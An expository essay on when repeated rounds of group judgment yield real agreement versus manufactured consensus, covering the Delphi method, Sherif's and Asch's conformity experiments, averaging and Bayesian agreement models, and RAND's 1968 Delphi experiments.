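# When repeated rounds of judgment produce real agreement and when they manufacture consensus

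## What repeated rounds of judgment are, and why answers converge

Many methods of forming a group judgment put the same question to the same participants more than once. The participants may be experts, members of the public or language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to respond to text with text. A round is one pass in which every participant gives a judgment. Between rounds, the organizer usually shows participants some information about the others' answers, such as the median, the spread or the reasons given. This information is called group feedback, and people's answers tend to converge after they see it.

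Suppose five people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100. They answer 20, 40, 60, 90 and 200. The organizer tells them that the median is 60, and in the second round all five answer 60. The range of answers has fallen from 180 to zero, but the median is still 40 away from the truth. The mean has moved further from the truth, from 82 to 60, and the person who said 90 has given up the best estimate. The average individual error fell from 58 to 40, so anyone who scored the participants individually would record an improvement.

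Convergence is a fall in the spread of answers from one round to the next, whatever the cause. Agreement is real when participants reach it because they took in relevant information or reasons they had lacked. This would have happened if the person who said 90 had described a measurement the others did not know of, and they had moved to 90 because of it. Manufactured consensus is agreement that comes from pressure, anchoring, selection or the procedure itself, and that would have formed around another answer had these been different. An example would be all five moving to 150 after the organizer announced a median of 150. The final answers can be equally close together in both cases. Mixtures are also common, since some members of a group may learn something while others give way.

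### The Delphi method

The best-known procedure of this kind is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, began developing in the late 1940s. Panelists answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again. *Delphi* (Dalkey, 1967) describes a typical exercise at RAND.

1. Each panelist privately estimates a set of numbers, for example the dates by which certain technologies will exist.
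2. The organizer reports the median and the interquartile range (the span that holds the middle half of the answers) and invites revisions.
3. Panelists whose answers lie far from the median, for instance outside the interquartile range, justify them. The organizer summarizes the justifications for the whole panel and collects counterarguments.
4. The panel sees the counterarguments and estimates again. The organizer reports the final median as the group's answer.

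The design addresses known faults of committees. Dalkey cited studies in which the member who talked most swayed the group, although influence on the group had no significant correlation with competence. Anonymity weakens that member's influence, and controlled feedback cuts out irrelevant and repetitive talk. Because the group's answer is a median, the panel does not have to reach unanimity, and Dalkey expected some spread of opinion to remain in the final round. The third step still puts pressure on outliers to move toward the group, because only they have to write a justification, and they can avoid it by moving their answers inside the range.

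### Causes of convergence

Organizers hope that answers converge because panelists share information or reasons, as when one panelist knows a fact or sees a flaw in a common argument and the others accept it. Another panelist may learn no new facts but still change their answer because they think so many competent people are unlikely to be wrong. This is informational influence, which means changing an answer because others' answers seem to be evidence about the truth. Normative influence means changing an answer to fit in or to avoid the consequences of dissent. Anchoring occurs when a number or position that someone has already seen draws their later judgment toward it, whether or not it carries information. It requires neither respect for the group nor fear of it.

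Some convergence happens without any contact with the group. Dalkey described an experiment by Brown and Helmer in which 23 people answered twenty almanac-type questions, saw feedback and answered again. A control group of 11 people answered the same questions twice, without feedback or a reminder of their first answers. The two groups converged by comparable amounts on all but two questions, and the control group's second answers were just as accurate. Dalkey concluded that "rethinking" was a major factor. Feedback still had an effect, since the second interquartile range lay inside the first on all twenty questions for the group that saw it, but on only thirteen for the control group. With so few people, the experiment gives only a rough idea of how much rethinking and feedback each contributed.

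Fatigue can also move answers. In the summer of 1967, Dalkey and colleagues had ten graduate students answer some questions by anonymous questionnaire and others in structured discussion. The researchers had presumed that discussion would pass on more information, but the questionnaire did at least as well. Its answers were more accurate in the second round than in the fourth and last. The students had done each set of questions in one afternoon, and Dalkey could not tell whether they were tired or whether all the useful information had come out by the second round and the estimates merely drifted afterwards.

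The spread can shrink even if nobody changes their answer. If the person who said 200 in the opening example drops out, the gap between the highest and lowest answers falls from 180 to 70. The median of the remaining four is 50, further from the truth than before. If a researcher reports only the final round, the dissenter's departure will look like growing agreement.

The organizer can shape the outcome in other ways, deliberately or not. In *Delphi Assessment* (1974), a critical review that RAND itself published, Sackman asked how directors handle dropouts, which questions they remove or reword between rounds, and whether they encourage conformity or dissent. Sackman also asked whether showing only interquartile ranges misleads readers, since these leave out the lowest and highest quarters of the answers. These questions apply to any Delphi study and do not show that a particular director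 abused the method, though Sackman went on to charge Delphi with "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus".

### Why deferring to others can be rational

People can move toward the group because doing so improves their estimates, not just to conform. Suppose two people are equally good at estimating some quantity, and their errors are independent and unbiased. The midpoint of their guesses has half the error variance of either guess, so each does better on average by moving to the midpoint than by standing firm, even without hearing the other's reasons. This benefit depends largely on independence. If four colleagues all took their figure from one newspaper, their agreement provides about as much evidence as the newspaper alone.

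Dalkey also pointed out that the median is at least as accurate as the answers of half the respondents. In the opening example, the people who said 20, 40 and 200 all reduced their error by moving to 60. Only the person who said 90 increased their error, but nobody in the group knew who that person was.

In *Improving the Delphi process*, Bolger and Wright (2011) reviewed research in social psychology and concluded that people usually give their own opinion too much weight and move too little toward other people's answers. They argued that a Delphi panel gains accuracy when members further from the truth move toward it more than members who are already closer. Panelists therefore need some cue to who is right, but the available cues can be poor. Bolger and Wright warned that a panelist's confidence may signal status instead of expertise, and that pressure toward consensus can reduce accuracy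 when a minority has a valid point. Dalkey had likewise found no significant general correlation between panelists' self-ratings and their accuracy, although the more confident subgroups did slightly better. Bolger and Wright therefore recommended including detailed reasoning in the feedback, so that panelists have more than a number to evaluate.

### Sherif's light and Asch's lines

Two series of laboratory experiments show how much agreement can arise without information to support it. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif used an illusion in which a fixed point of light in a completely dark room appears to move, because the eye has nothing to locate it against. Sherif (1935), in *A Study of Some Social Factors in Perception*, first had 19 people judge alone, 100 times each, how far the light had moved. Each person settled into a personal range, and their median judgments ran from 0.36 to 9.62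 inches.

Sherif then formed groups of two or three who called out their judgments in the dark. When people had judged alone first, their medians gradually converged. In one pair, the medians started 6.81 inches apart and were 0.34 inches apart after three joint sessions. When people first saw the light in a group, they converged at once, with differences of less than a tenth of an inch in each of the four pairs, and they largely kept to the group's norm in a later session alone. Only about 25% of participants thought the others had influenced them.

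In a later experiment, reported in *An Experimental Approach to the Study of Attitudes* (1937), Sherif chose the norms in advance. He paired seven people, one at a time, with a partner who was secretly working with the experimenter and gave estimates close to an assigned distance, which differed for each pair. Each of the seven then judged alone.

| Partner's assigned norm (inches) | Uninformed member's median, with partner | Uninformed member's median, alone afterwards |
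|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.36 | 2.62 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 3.77 |
| 4 | 4.61 | 4.57 |
| 5 | 5.20 | 5.21 |
| 6 | 5.50 | 5.42 |
| 7 | 5.94 | 6.18 |
| 8 | 7.40 | 7.83 |

The sample is only seven people, but their medians fall in exactly the order of the assigned norms, which would happen by chance once in 5,040 times. In five of the seven pairs, the uninformed member came closer to the planted norm alone than with the partner. One of them reported resenting the partner's monotonous answers and probably overshooting to avoid being influenced, which there was no reason to do once the partner was gone.

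Sherif's participants had little else to go on, so it was reasonable for them to listen to each other. Solomon Asch instead asked a question that anyone could answer by looking. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) reports on 123 male college students who had to say which of three lines matched a fourth. Each student sat among six to eight others instructed to give the same wrong answer aloud on 12 of the 18 trials. People judging alone err less than 1% of the time, but on these 12 trials the students gave the majority's wrong answer 36.8% of the time. About a quarter of the students never did. A single opponent had almost no effect, three opponents raised the error rate to 31.8%, and larger majorities added little. With one truthful partner, students erred only a fourth as often.

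Asch's interviews in *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956) show that students could give the same wrong answer for different reasons. Some who yielded reasoned that so many people were probably right, which is informational influence. Others still saw the lines correctly but could not bear to oppose the group openly, which is normative influence. Counting errors cannot separate the two. Belief did not determine behavior either, since some students who came to think the majority was right kept reporting what they saw.

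The effect extends beyond American students of the 1950s. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 people in Bern and found an error rate of 33%, or 25% when correct answers earned money. On political questions, where no answer is correct, 38% of responses conformed. They also describe an earlier experiment by Crutchfield in which participants answered anonymously. Of 50 people who saw a planted majority, 58% agreed that a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, compared with 19% of 40 who answered without seeing one. Anonymity of the kind Delphi provides makes dissent easier, but other people's answers keep much of their influence.

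An arbitrary norm can also outlast everyone who started it. Jacobs and Campbell (1961) filled a small group mostly with stooges who publicly exaggerated how far a light seemed to move, the same illusion Sherif had used. *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties* (Baum, Richerson and colleagues) describes how the experimenters then replaced the stooges step by step with uninformed newcomers, and later replaced those newcomers with others. *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* (Mesoudi and Whiten, 2008) reports that significant traces of the exaggeration lasted four or five such generations after the last stooge had left, before judgments returned to the level of untouched control groups. So new members who endorse a standing consensus do not necessarily confirm it independently. Zucker (1977) found that the norm passed on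 more faithfully when the instructions told participants that they belonged to an organization.

### Five tests

The accuracy test checks whether the group's answer moves toward a known truth, not just whether its spread shrinks. It immediately exposes the failure in the opening example. Dalkey reported that in Delphi exercises on questions with checkable answers, the median moved toward the truth more often than not. Passing doesn't show why the answer improved, since a panel that gives in to a domineering member who happens to be right will also pass. The test can't be used when no answer can be checked, as with many questions of value and with long-range forecasts at the time people make them. For such questions, Dalkey wrote, "all we can say is that opinions do converge during the exercise". A good record on almanac questions is at best indirect support for a panel's answers to questions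 that can't be checked.

In a no-feedback control, people answer again without seeing others' answers. This separates rethinking from influence, as in Brown and Helmer's comparison, so that feedback isn't credited with an improvement that a second look would have produced anyway. If the group with feedback converges more, the control can't show whether the extra movement came from evidence, pressure or anchoring.

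In a false-feedback test, participants see an invented group answer. If they move toward it, the procedure can produce agreement on a figure that isn't based on anyone's judgment. The participants may still be acting reasonably, because they believe the figure summarizes real judgments, and they may be right to give real judgments some weight. The test also does not show how much of their movement under honest feedback came from the reasons given with it.

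A private retest checks whether participants still hold the agreed answer when asked alone later. A return to the old answer suggests that they had only complied in public, though forgetting or new information could also explain it. *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* applied the test to 37 children who had seen other children's ratings of faces. A day later, they still rated faces higher if their peers had, but lower peer ratings had no detectable effect. Persistence does not show that an answer is well founded, since Sherif's participants kept following arbitrary norms when alone in the dark room and apparently believed them.

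The rerun test repeats the process with another panel, order, starting point or procedure to see whether the result is the same. One of Sherif's 1935 groups accidentally came close to such a test. In their first session, all three members most often judged that the light had not moved, and one of them had checked by holding up a finger between eye and light. The experimenter told them to keep still from then on. Their most frequent judgment rose to four inches and stayed there, even when each judged alone. Different results like these are strong evidence that the agreement depended on the procedure, but matching results are weaker evidence that the agreement was sound, because separate panels can share a mistake. Sherif's groups differed over how far the light had moved, but nearly all of them agreed that it had moved, although it was stationary throughout.

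## What the mathematics of repeated exchange guarantees

Mathematical models of repeated exchange help explain how groups like Sherif's can agree on something false, because they separate the conditions for agreement from the conditions for being right. In one family of models, people average each other's answers. In another, ideal reasoners treat each other's answers as evidence.

### Averaging until everyone agrees

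The social psychologist John French proposed the averaging model in 1956 as a theory of power. In his model, opinions are points on a line, and people move toward those who have power over them. *The Concept of Power* (Dahl, 1957) reports that French defined A's power over B as the greatest force A can exert on B's opinion minus the greatest resistance B can put up. The statistician Morris DeGroot (1974) used the same mathematics to describe how a group could pool its members' estimates or probabilities.

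In each round, every member replaces their answer with a weighted mean of the previous round's answers, including their own. The weights are never negative, and each member's weights add up to 1. If x(t) is the list of answers in round t, and W is a table with one row of weights per member, the whole process is

x(t+1) = W x(t).

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo estimate a quantity, and their first answers are 30, 60 and 90. Ana gives her own answer a weight of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, so her row of W is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Ben's row is (0.4, 0.6, 0), so he gives Cleo's answer no weight. Cleo's row is (0.4, 0, 0.6). In the second round, Ana answers 0.8 × 30 + 0.1 × 60 + 0.1 × 90 = 39.

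| Round | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| 2 | 39 | 48 | 66 | 51 |
| 3 | 42.6 | 44.4 | 55.2 | 47.4 |
| 4 | 44.0 | 43.7 | 50.2 | 46.0 |
| 5 | 44.6 | 43.8 | 47.7 | 45.4 |
| Limit | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

We can calculate the limit without running the rounds by using three influence weights s that add up to 1 and satisfy sW = s. These are 2/3 for Ana and 1/6 each for Ben and Cleo. The weighted mean of the answers never changes, because s x(t+1) = sW x(t) = s x(t). It starts at 2/3 × 30 + 1/6 × 60 + 1/6 × 90 = 45, so once all three give the same answer, that answer must be 45.

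In any group that reaches consensus, the shared answer is a weighted mean of the members' first answers, and the weights depend only on who listens to whom and how much. A group reaches consensus from every possible set of first answers exactly when, after some number of rounds, at least one member's first answer has some weight in everyone's current answer. Two factions that ignore each other fail this condition, as do two people who each adopt the other's last answer in full, because they swap answers forever. Most groups that talk at all will meet the condition, but neither it nor the weights depend on which answers are correct.

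If the true value is 70, the mean of the first answers was off by 10 and the consensus is off by 25. The average individual error also rises, from 23.3 to 25. Cleo's second answer, 66, is the closest anyone gets to the true value in any round, but further averaging moves her away from it.

The three would have settled on 75 if Cleo had held Ana's position, with the same first answers and the same pattern of weights around her. A rerun test that changed who listened to whom would therefore show how much this agreement depends on the procedure. A private retest would not, because each of them sincerely holds the answer 45 by the end. The result also moves closer to Ana's first answer as she gives herself more weight. If she had given herself a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, the group would have ended at 52.5, and if she had given the others no weight, it would have ended at her own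 30.

### Lehrer and Wagner's defense of averaging

The philosophers Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner argued in *Rational Consensus in Science and Society* (1981) that a consensus of this kind is rational. Their weights express how much each member respects the others as judges of the question. Suppose Ana has some respect for Ben's judgment but keeps her answer at 30 after hearing his. She is acting as if his weight were zero, which contradicts her opinion of him. To be consistent, she has to average. If they still disagree afterwards and she still respects him, she has to average again for the same reason, and so on until they agree.

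The argument for averaging once is fairly strong, at least for someone who accepts that respecting another person's judgment means giving it a weight. Averaging again is harder to justify, because by the second round Ana has already taken Ben's estimate into account. His new answer reflects how far other people moved him, but he has made no new measurement and offered no new reason. If she averages again, she risks counting the same evidence twice.

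Lehrer and Wagner replied that successive rounds can use different information. The first set of weights expresses how well members judge the question, the second how well they judge one another's expertise, the third how well they judge one another's ability to recognize expertise, and so on. In the example, Ben gives Cleo no weight at first, but he trusts Ana, and Ana gives Cleo some weight. After two rounds of averaging, Cleo's first answer has a weight of 0.04 in Ben's answer. If Ana is good at recognizing experts, Ben has a reason to give Cleo some weight.

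This answers the double-counting objection only if people really have these higher-order opinions. I may know whether a colleague is good at identifying good forecasters, but hardly anyone could say how good a colleague is at identifying people who can identify good judges of forecasters. Using the same table W in every round avoids the need for these opinions by assuming that the best judges of the subject are also the best judges of expertise at every level. Dalkey's finding that self-ratings barely tracked accuracy gives little reason to expect that.

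The choice of a weighted arithmetic mean also needs to be justified. If Ana, Ben and Cleo used the same weights but took geometric means, they would agree on about 40 instead of 45. They can't choose between the formulas based on their respect for one another. They would need to know something about how their errors arise, and with that knowledge they could calculate the best combination of their first answers directly and skip the rounds.

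Averaging is easier to defend when there is no fact to get right. Friends choosing a restaurant may give weight to each other's opinions because they care what the others want, and they may keep adjusting because they still want to eat together. A friend who hardly moves may have a stronger preference, and it can be reasonable for the others to give way. The result is a fair settlement among people who want one. This defense doesn't apply to three engineers estimating the load on a bridge, because the load has a true value that they could agree on and still get wrong.

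Lehrer later wrote in *Consensus in art and science* that convergence in the model depended on how the members were connected. French's model and Lehrer and Wagner's use the same equation, although French's weights describe power and Lehrer and Wagner's describe respect. A group that defers to a bully will therefore produce the same figures as one that defers to an expert if their weights are the same.

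### Hearing the same evidence twice

In *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, the economists DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) use the averaging model to describe persuasion bias, which is people's failure to allow for repetition in the information they receive. Because of this bias, a person's influence depends on how well connected they are as well as how accurate they are.

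Ben's answers show the mistake. In the second round, he gives Ana's first answer, 30, a weight of 0.4. In the third round, he also averages in her new answer, 39. Most of that 39 comes from the 30 he has already counted, and some of it comes from his own 60. Her first answer now has a weight of 0.56 in his answer, though she has learned nothing about the quantity except what Ben and Cleo told her.

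Ben could have done much better with the same messages by working out the original estimates instead of naively averaging. If he knows Ana's weights, he can subtract 0.8 × 30 and 0.1 × 60 from her 39. That leaves 9, which is 0.1 × 90, so Cleo must have said 90. Cleo can recover Ben's 60 in the same way. After Ana's second answer, all three could know all three original estimates. If they thought these equally reliable, with independent errors, they would agree on 60 and stop.

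DeMarzo and colleagues also found that people with persuasion bias come to disagree along a single line, even when they hold opinions on many unrelated issues. In the example, the gap between Ben and Cleo shrinks by 40% a round, while the gap between Ana and the midpoint of the other two shrinks by 60%. After enough rounds, nearly all the remaining disagreement is between Ben and Cleo, with Ana in the middle. The same would happen on taxes, diet or the height of a building, as long as the three listened to each other in the same proportions and Ben and Cleo started apart. An observer might mistake this pattern for two coherent worldviews, even though it reflects only who talks to whom.

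### When a large group gets it right

Averaging can still improve accuracy. Suppose each person's first answer is the truth plus an independent error, and that these errors average zero and all have the same variance. The variance of the consensus is then the variance of one person's error multiplied by the sum of the squared influence weights. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, that sum is 4/9 + 1/36 + 1/36 = 1/2, whereas equal weights would give 1/3. On average, their consensus is more accurate than any one of them alone, but only as accurate as the consensus of two people whose answers count equally.

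Golub and Jackson (2010) prove in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* that, as such a group grows, all opinions converge to the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential member shrinks toward zero. The "if" direction follows from the formula above, because the sum of the squared weights can never exceed the largest weight.

Adding people does not necessarily dilute anyone's influence. Suppose Ana has 1,000 listeners instead of two. Each gives her opinion a weight of 0.4 and their own 0.6, while she gives her own 0.8 and divides the remaining 0.2 among them. Her influence is still 2/3, and the crowd of 1,001 is only about as reliable as two people with equal influence. Golub and Jackson show that a prominent group can also obstruct learning. If everyone keeps listening to the same few commentators, the commentators' errors remain in the consensus however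 large the audience becomes.

They also found that how quickly a group approaches consensus is unrelated to whether it reaches the truth. If a thousand people all copy Ana, they agree after one round, but they all end up with her error. If they all take the plain mean of everyone's answers, they also agree after one round, but averaging nearly eliminates their errors. If they sit in a circle and each person repeatedly takes the plain mean of their own answer and their two neighbors' answers, they need very many rounds to agree, but they arrive at the same mean of all the first answers.

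The theorem assumes that everybody starts with independent information. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) considers networks where some people start with none. The weight of an informed person's signal then depends on how many people are in that person's neighborhood and how well connected those people are. As a result, a network that would have pooled all the signals in Golub and Jackson's model may settle on an answer that reflects only a fraction of them. The independence assumption matters just as much, because if everyone shares a bias, as nearly all of Sherif's participants did, spreading influence evenly doesn't remove it.

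### Ideal reasoners

If Ben works backwards from Ana's answer to what she must have heard, he is reasoning much like a Bayesian. Bayesians start with prior probabilities and, as evidence arrives, use the rules of probability to revise them into posteriors. This may give a different result from averaging. Bradley (2007), in *Reaching a consensus*, argues that rationality requires people to take account of the information in others' judgments, and that the result may violate the constraints that theories of aggregation place on a collective judgment.

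In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Aumann proved the basic result about Bayesians who disagree. If two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, then these posteriors are equal, even if the two people have seen entirely different evidence. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end.

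Aumann's theorem establishes what must be true once the posteriors are common knowledge, but not how they become common knowledge. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) describes a procedure in which two people take turns stating their current probabilities and revise them in light of what they hear. If they have the same priors, and each could have received only finitely many different pieces of information, they always reach the same probability after finitely many steps. This is because each statement either rules out some possibilities or changes nothing, and there are only finitely many to rule out.

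Suppose someone draws a whole number from 1 to 9 at random, and the question is whether it is 3 or 4. Ana learns only whether the number is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Ben learns only whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8 or equal to 9. The number is 1.

1. Ana knows the number is 1, 2 or 3, so she says 1/3. She would have said the same for 4–6 but zero for 7–9, so Ben learns that the number is at most 6.
2. Ben knows the number is between 1 and 4 and says 1/2. If his range had been 5–8, he would now have said zero, so Ana learns that the number is at most 4.
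3. Ana says 1/3 again. If her range had been 4–6, she would now have known that the number was 4 and said 1.
4. Ben concludes that the number is not 4. He also says 1/3, and they agree.

Ana never changed her answer. Ben changed his because he learned something new when she repeated 1/3, not to compromise. A review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* on the online forum LessWrong contrasts this with haggling in a market, where two people who start at 10% and 90% bargain toward a number in between. A Bayesian instead asks what the other person must have seen to give their answer.

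Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also showed that, for any number n, there are cases where two people repeat the same conflicting probabilities for n − 1 steps and then agree at step n. In such a case, an organizer who ended the exchange because the answers had stopped changing would record a deadlock, even though the two people would have agreed if they had continued.

### Two coins

In the example with the drawn number, Ana and Ben end with the probability they would have reached by telling each other everything. This does not always happen. Suppose each now sees one fair coin, hidden from the other, and both are asked for the probability that the coins match. Ana sees heads. Ben's coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, so she says 1/2. Ben reasons the same way and also says 1/2. Neither learns anything from the other's answer, because each would have said 1/2 whatever their coin showed,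 so they would still agree on 1/2 after a thousand rounds.

Together, Ana and Ben have enough information to know the answer for certain. If Ana said "heads", Ben would know it at once. Nobody has pressured them, they haven't anchored on a number, and neither has made a mistake. Over many repetitions, their forecast would even look well calibrated, because fair coins match half the time. But its squared error would be 1/4 every time, while the answer from pooling their information would have no error.

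Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis recognized that exchanging probabilities can miss the pooled answer, but called such examples "rare". In their model, if the probabilities are drawn at random, the exchange reaches the pooled answer in one step with probability 1. The LessWrong review explains why with an example in which two people each roll a die and state the probability that the rolls match. If both dice are fair, each person says 1/6 whatever they rolled. If every face has a slightly different chance of coming up, the stated probability reveals which face the person rolled.

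The same repair works for the coins, but only in theory. If each coin lands heads 51% of the time, Ana says 0.51 after heads and 0.49 after tails, so Ben can tell which she saw. If she rounds to "about even", as most people would, he can't. The rarity result requires people to state exact probabilities and listeners to know exactly how evidence would have produced each one.

*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) describes Scott Aaronson's protocol for exchanging rounded messages. Each person says only whether their estimate is "low", "medium" or "high" compared with what an outsider who had heard the conversation would expect. The number of messages needed to reach approximate agreement depends on how close the agreement has to be, not on how much the two people know. Experts can therefore agree while most of what they know remains unsaid.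 With the slightly biased coins and a tolerance of 0.1, both people would say "medium" and learn nothing.

Frongillo and colleagues also give a condition under which agreement implies accuracy, meaning closeness to what the two would believe if they shared everything. Their information must consist of substitutes, so that learning what Ana knows helps less if one already knows what Ben knows, and this must remain true at every stage of the conversation. The coins violate this condition as much as possible, because Ana's coin reveals nothing alone but determines the answer when combined with Ben's. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong, 2022) shows that there is also no false consensus if people's private information is independent given the outcome. Two medical tests for one disease may satisfy this condition if their errors have separate causes. The coins violate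 it, because anyone who knows that they match can infer one from the other.

Many practical questions resemble the coins more than the tests. Suppose one engineer knows that a valve fails at 200 degrees, and another knows that the pipe beside it reaches 210. Neither fact is alarming alone, so both engineers may report a low risk of failure and agree. The median of their estimates would also be low, but both would raise their estimates if each briefly explained their reasoning to the other.

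People can also agree too early when their evidence points the same way. In another example from the LessWrong review, a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 90% of the time or one that lands tails 90% of the time. Someone flips it twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one flip, chosen at random, and neither knows which flip the other saw. Both see heads, so each thinks it 90% likely that the coin favors heads. Averaging their estimates would keep both at 90%, no matter how many rounds they repeated. But when Abigail states her estimate, Benjamin raises his to about 94%, because she may have seen the other flip. If they also told each other which flip they saw, they would end at 90% if it was the same flip and at about 99% if it was not.

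Bayesians can allow for overlapping evidence when they can infer enough about it from each other's statements. *A Note on Prediction Markets* (Dawid and Mortera, 2017) uses the term "complete consensus" for agreement on the forecast that all the private information together would support. In one of its examples, two experts see overlapping sets of trials, and each knows only the number of successes in their own set. The second expert can work out the first's number exactly from the first's stated probability, then combine both totals and allow for the trials they share. A panel that averages its forecasts makes no such correction. To make it, the experts need to know how large the overlap is, and people who have read some of the same newspapers seldom know that.

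An observer cannot tell from the sequence of answers alone which kind of exchange took place. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) prove in *Rational Dialogues* that any finite conversation, however crazy it sounds, could be rational in some context. A panel might therefore consist of ideal reasoners whether it moves steadily to its median or swings wildly. To judge what the panel's agreement is worth, an observer must know what the participants knew and how much of it they told each other.

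## RAND's 1968 experiments with the Delphi method

In a Delphi panel, the organizer controls what participants learn about each other's answers, so an experimenter can vary that information and measure the effect. RAND first used the method for a more practical purpose. *The Delphi Method*, Linstone and Turoff's 1975 handbook, describes an Air Force project of the early 1950s in which experts took the position of a Soviet strategic planner, chose the best industrial targets in the United States and estimated how many atomic bombs would cut munitions output by a given amount. The alternative was to collect data at great expense and run models almost too large for the computers of the time, and the results would still have depended on guesses about Soviet intelligence and policy. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the seven experts'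 estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs at first and from 167 to 360 at the end, so the highest fell from 100 times the lowest to about twice the lowest. Dalkey and Helmer's *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963) gave the aim of the method as "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts", but nobody could check whether the panel's consensus was right.

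The method spread anyway, and Dalkey (1969) guessed in *The Delphi Method*, a RAND memorandum, that organizations had recently finished, started or planned well over a hundred Delphi studies. The memorandum reports the experiments that RAND ran, mainly in 1968, to test whether the method made answers more accurate.

### Questions with known answers

The participants were paid students, mostly juniors, seniors and graduate students from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). They answered questions such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. They didn't know the answers but knew enough to estimate them, and the experimenters could look up the correct figures. A typical experiment had 20 questions. Between rounds, the students saw the median and the upper and lower quartiles of the group's answers.

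The memorandum's summary lists 10 experiments, with about 13,000 answers to some 350 questions, while the body gives 11 experiments, with close to 5,000 answers per round to some 300 questions. The answer totals may be compatible, since the summary appears to add the rounds together, but the other figures conflict. The body's count is better to use because it accompanies the description of the design. The main result covers 220 questions, 20 for each of 11 groups.

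First-round answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000. Dalkey therefore measured a group's error by the ratio of its median answer to the true answer, taking the absolute value of the ratio's natural logarithm. If the true answer is 100, medians of 50 and 200 both have an error of 0.69, and a median of 100 has an error of zero.

### Effects on accuracy

The table shows how the medians changed in the main comparison and in several smaller ones.

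| What happened between the rounds compared | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback of median and quartiles, 11 groups | 89 | 80 | 51 |
| No feedback, 24 hours' wait | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| Feedback, comparison group for the 24-hour test | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| No feedback, half an hour's wait | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Two rounds of feedback, the second with reasons | 8 | 1 | 11 |
| Two rounds of feedback, without reasons | 6 | 10 | 4 |

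In the main comparison, 64% of the medians that changed became more accurate, and every group had at least as many medians improve as worsen. The improvement was probably not due to chance, but it was small. Dalkey and Brown (1971) report in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions* that the average error in the control groups of the 1968 series fell from 1.04 to 1.00, which is like a median's error shrinking from a factor of 2.8 to a factor of 2.7.

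The no-feedback controls suggest that rethinking alone did not cause this improvement, but the evidence that feedback works better is thin. Without feedback, 13 medians improved and 16 worsened across the two tests. More time to think didn't help much either, since in a separate test the average error was lowest when students had about 30 seconds per question. But only one of the no-feedback tests had a parallel group with feedback, and the difference between them was small. Dalkey wrote that the no-feedback groups showed definite improvement once they received feedback in a third round. This was true of the half-hour group, where nine medians improved and five worsened, but not of the 24-hour group, where six improved and six worsened. In Brown and Helmer's earlier experiment, the control group had been just as accurate as the group with feedback.

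The evidence that Delphi outperforms face-to-face discussion is also weak. In what appears to be the 1967 test with ten graduate students, the questionnaire gave the more accurate answer on 13 of 20 questions and discussion on seven. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time, and Dalkey acknowledged that the result was not significant on its own. In a second experiment, 23 people answered alone, saw feedback and answered again, then talked in groups of two or three and answered a third time. Feedback improved eight medians and worsened four, while discussion improved nine and worsened eight.

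Dalkey also drew on a dissertation by Robert Campbell, in which Delphi groups forecast 13 of 16 economic indices more accurately than groups free to use any method, and did worse on two. Two of Campbell's Delphi groups later met to discuss some of the indices, and their answers got worse on seven of nine. But when two of the other groups did the same, their answers improved on six of nine. These results support Dalkey's more cautious conclusion, that discussion has no advantage over pooling anonymous estimates, more than they support the stronger claim that discussion usually makes estimates worse. *Group Judgment Technology*, an outline of a later project that Dalkey led, describes the advantage of anonymous feedback in these experiments as "slight".

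The results on reasons are more surprising, because exchanging reasons should turn convergence into real agreement. Students whose second answers lay outside the first round's interquartile range had to explain them, and the whole group saw a summary of the explanations before the third round. This did not improve accuracy, and none of the changes were statistically significant. The students may have had few useful reasons to offer. In the earlier example of the valve and the pipe, each engineer knew a fact that the other needed. Students guessing the number of telephones in Africa mostly had the same vague general knowledge, so their reasons added only more opinions. Dalkey noted that none of these experiments had fed back hard information.

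RAND next tried adding a relevant fact to the median and quartiles. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970) report in *The Delphi Method, IV* that this significantly increased accuracy and led students to change more answers. In one series described by Dalkey and Brown, the average error fell from 1.28 to 0.81 in the groups that received a fact, but only from 1.20 to 1.14 in the control groups. The students could clearly use good information when they had it, but other students' answers and explanations apparently contained little of it.

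### Holdouts and swingers

Dalkey wanted to know why feedback improved the medians. For each question, he divided the students into holdouts, who gave the same answer in both rounds, and swingers, who changed theirs. The further a student's first answer was from the median, the more likely the student was to change it, so the holdouts clustered near the median. Surprisingly many swingers moved exactly to the nearest quartile, which suggests that the reported range gave them a target.

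The median does not change when people simply move toward it. In the example of five people who answered 20, 40, 60, 90 and 200, the median was 60 and stayed at 60 after everyone moved there. It can change only if the middle person moves or someone else crosses it. If the person who said 40 switches to 75, the median rises to 75, because the answers in order are now 20, 60, 75, 90 and 200.

A mean, by contrast, shifts when anyone's answer does, unless the moves cancel out. Dalkey used geometric means to show how convergence could improve a group's answer. Suppose half of a panel are holdouts who stay at 90 and half are swingers who start at 40. The geometric mean is the square root of 90 × 40, which is 60. The swingers see this and move to 60. Their move raises the mean to the square root of 90 × 60, or about 73, which is closer to the holdouts' answer.

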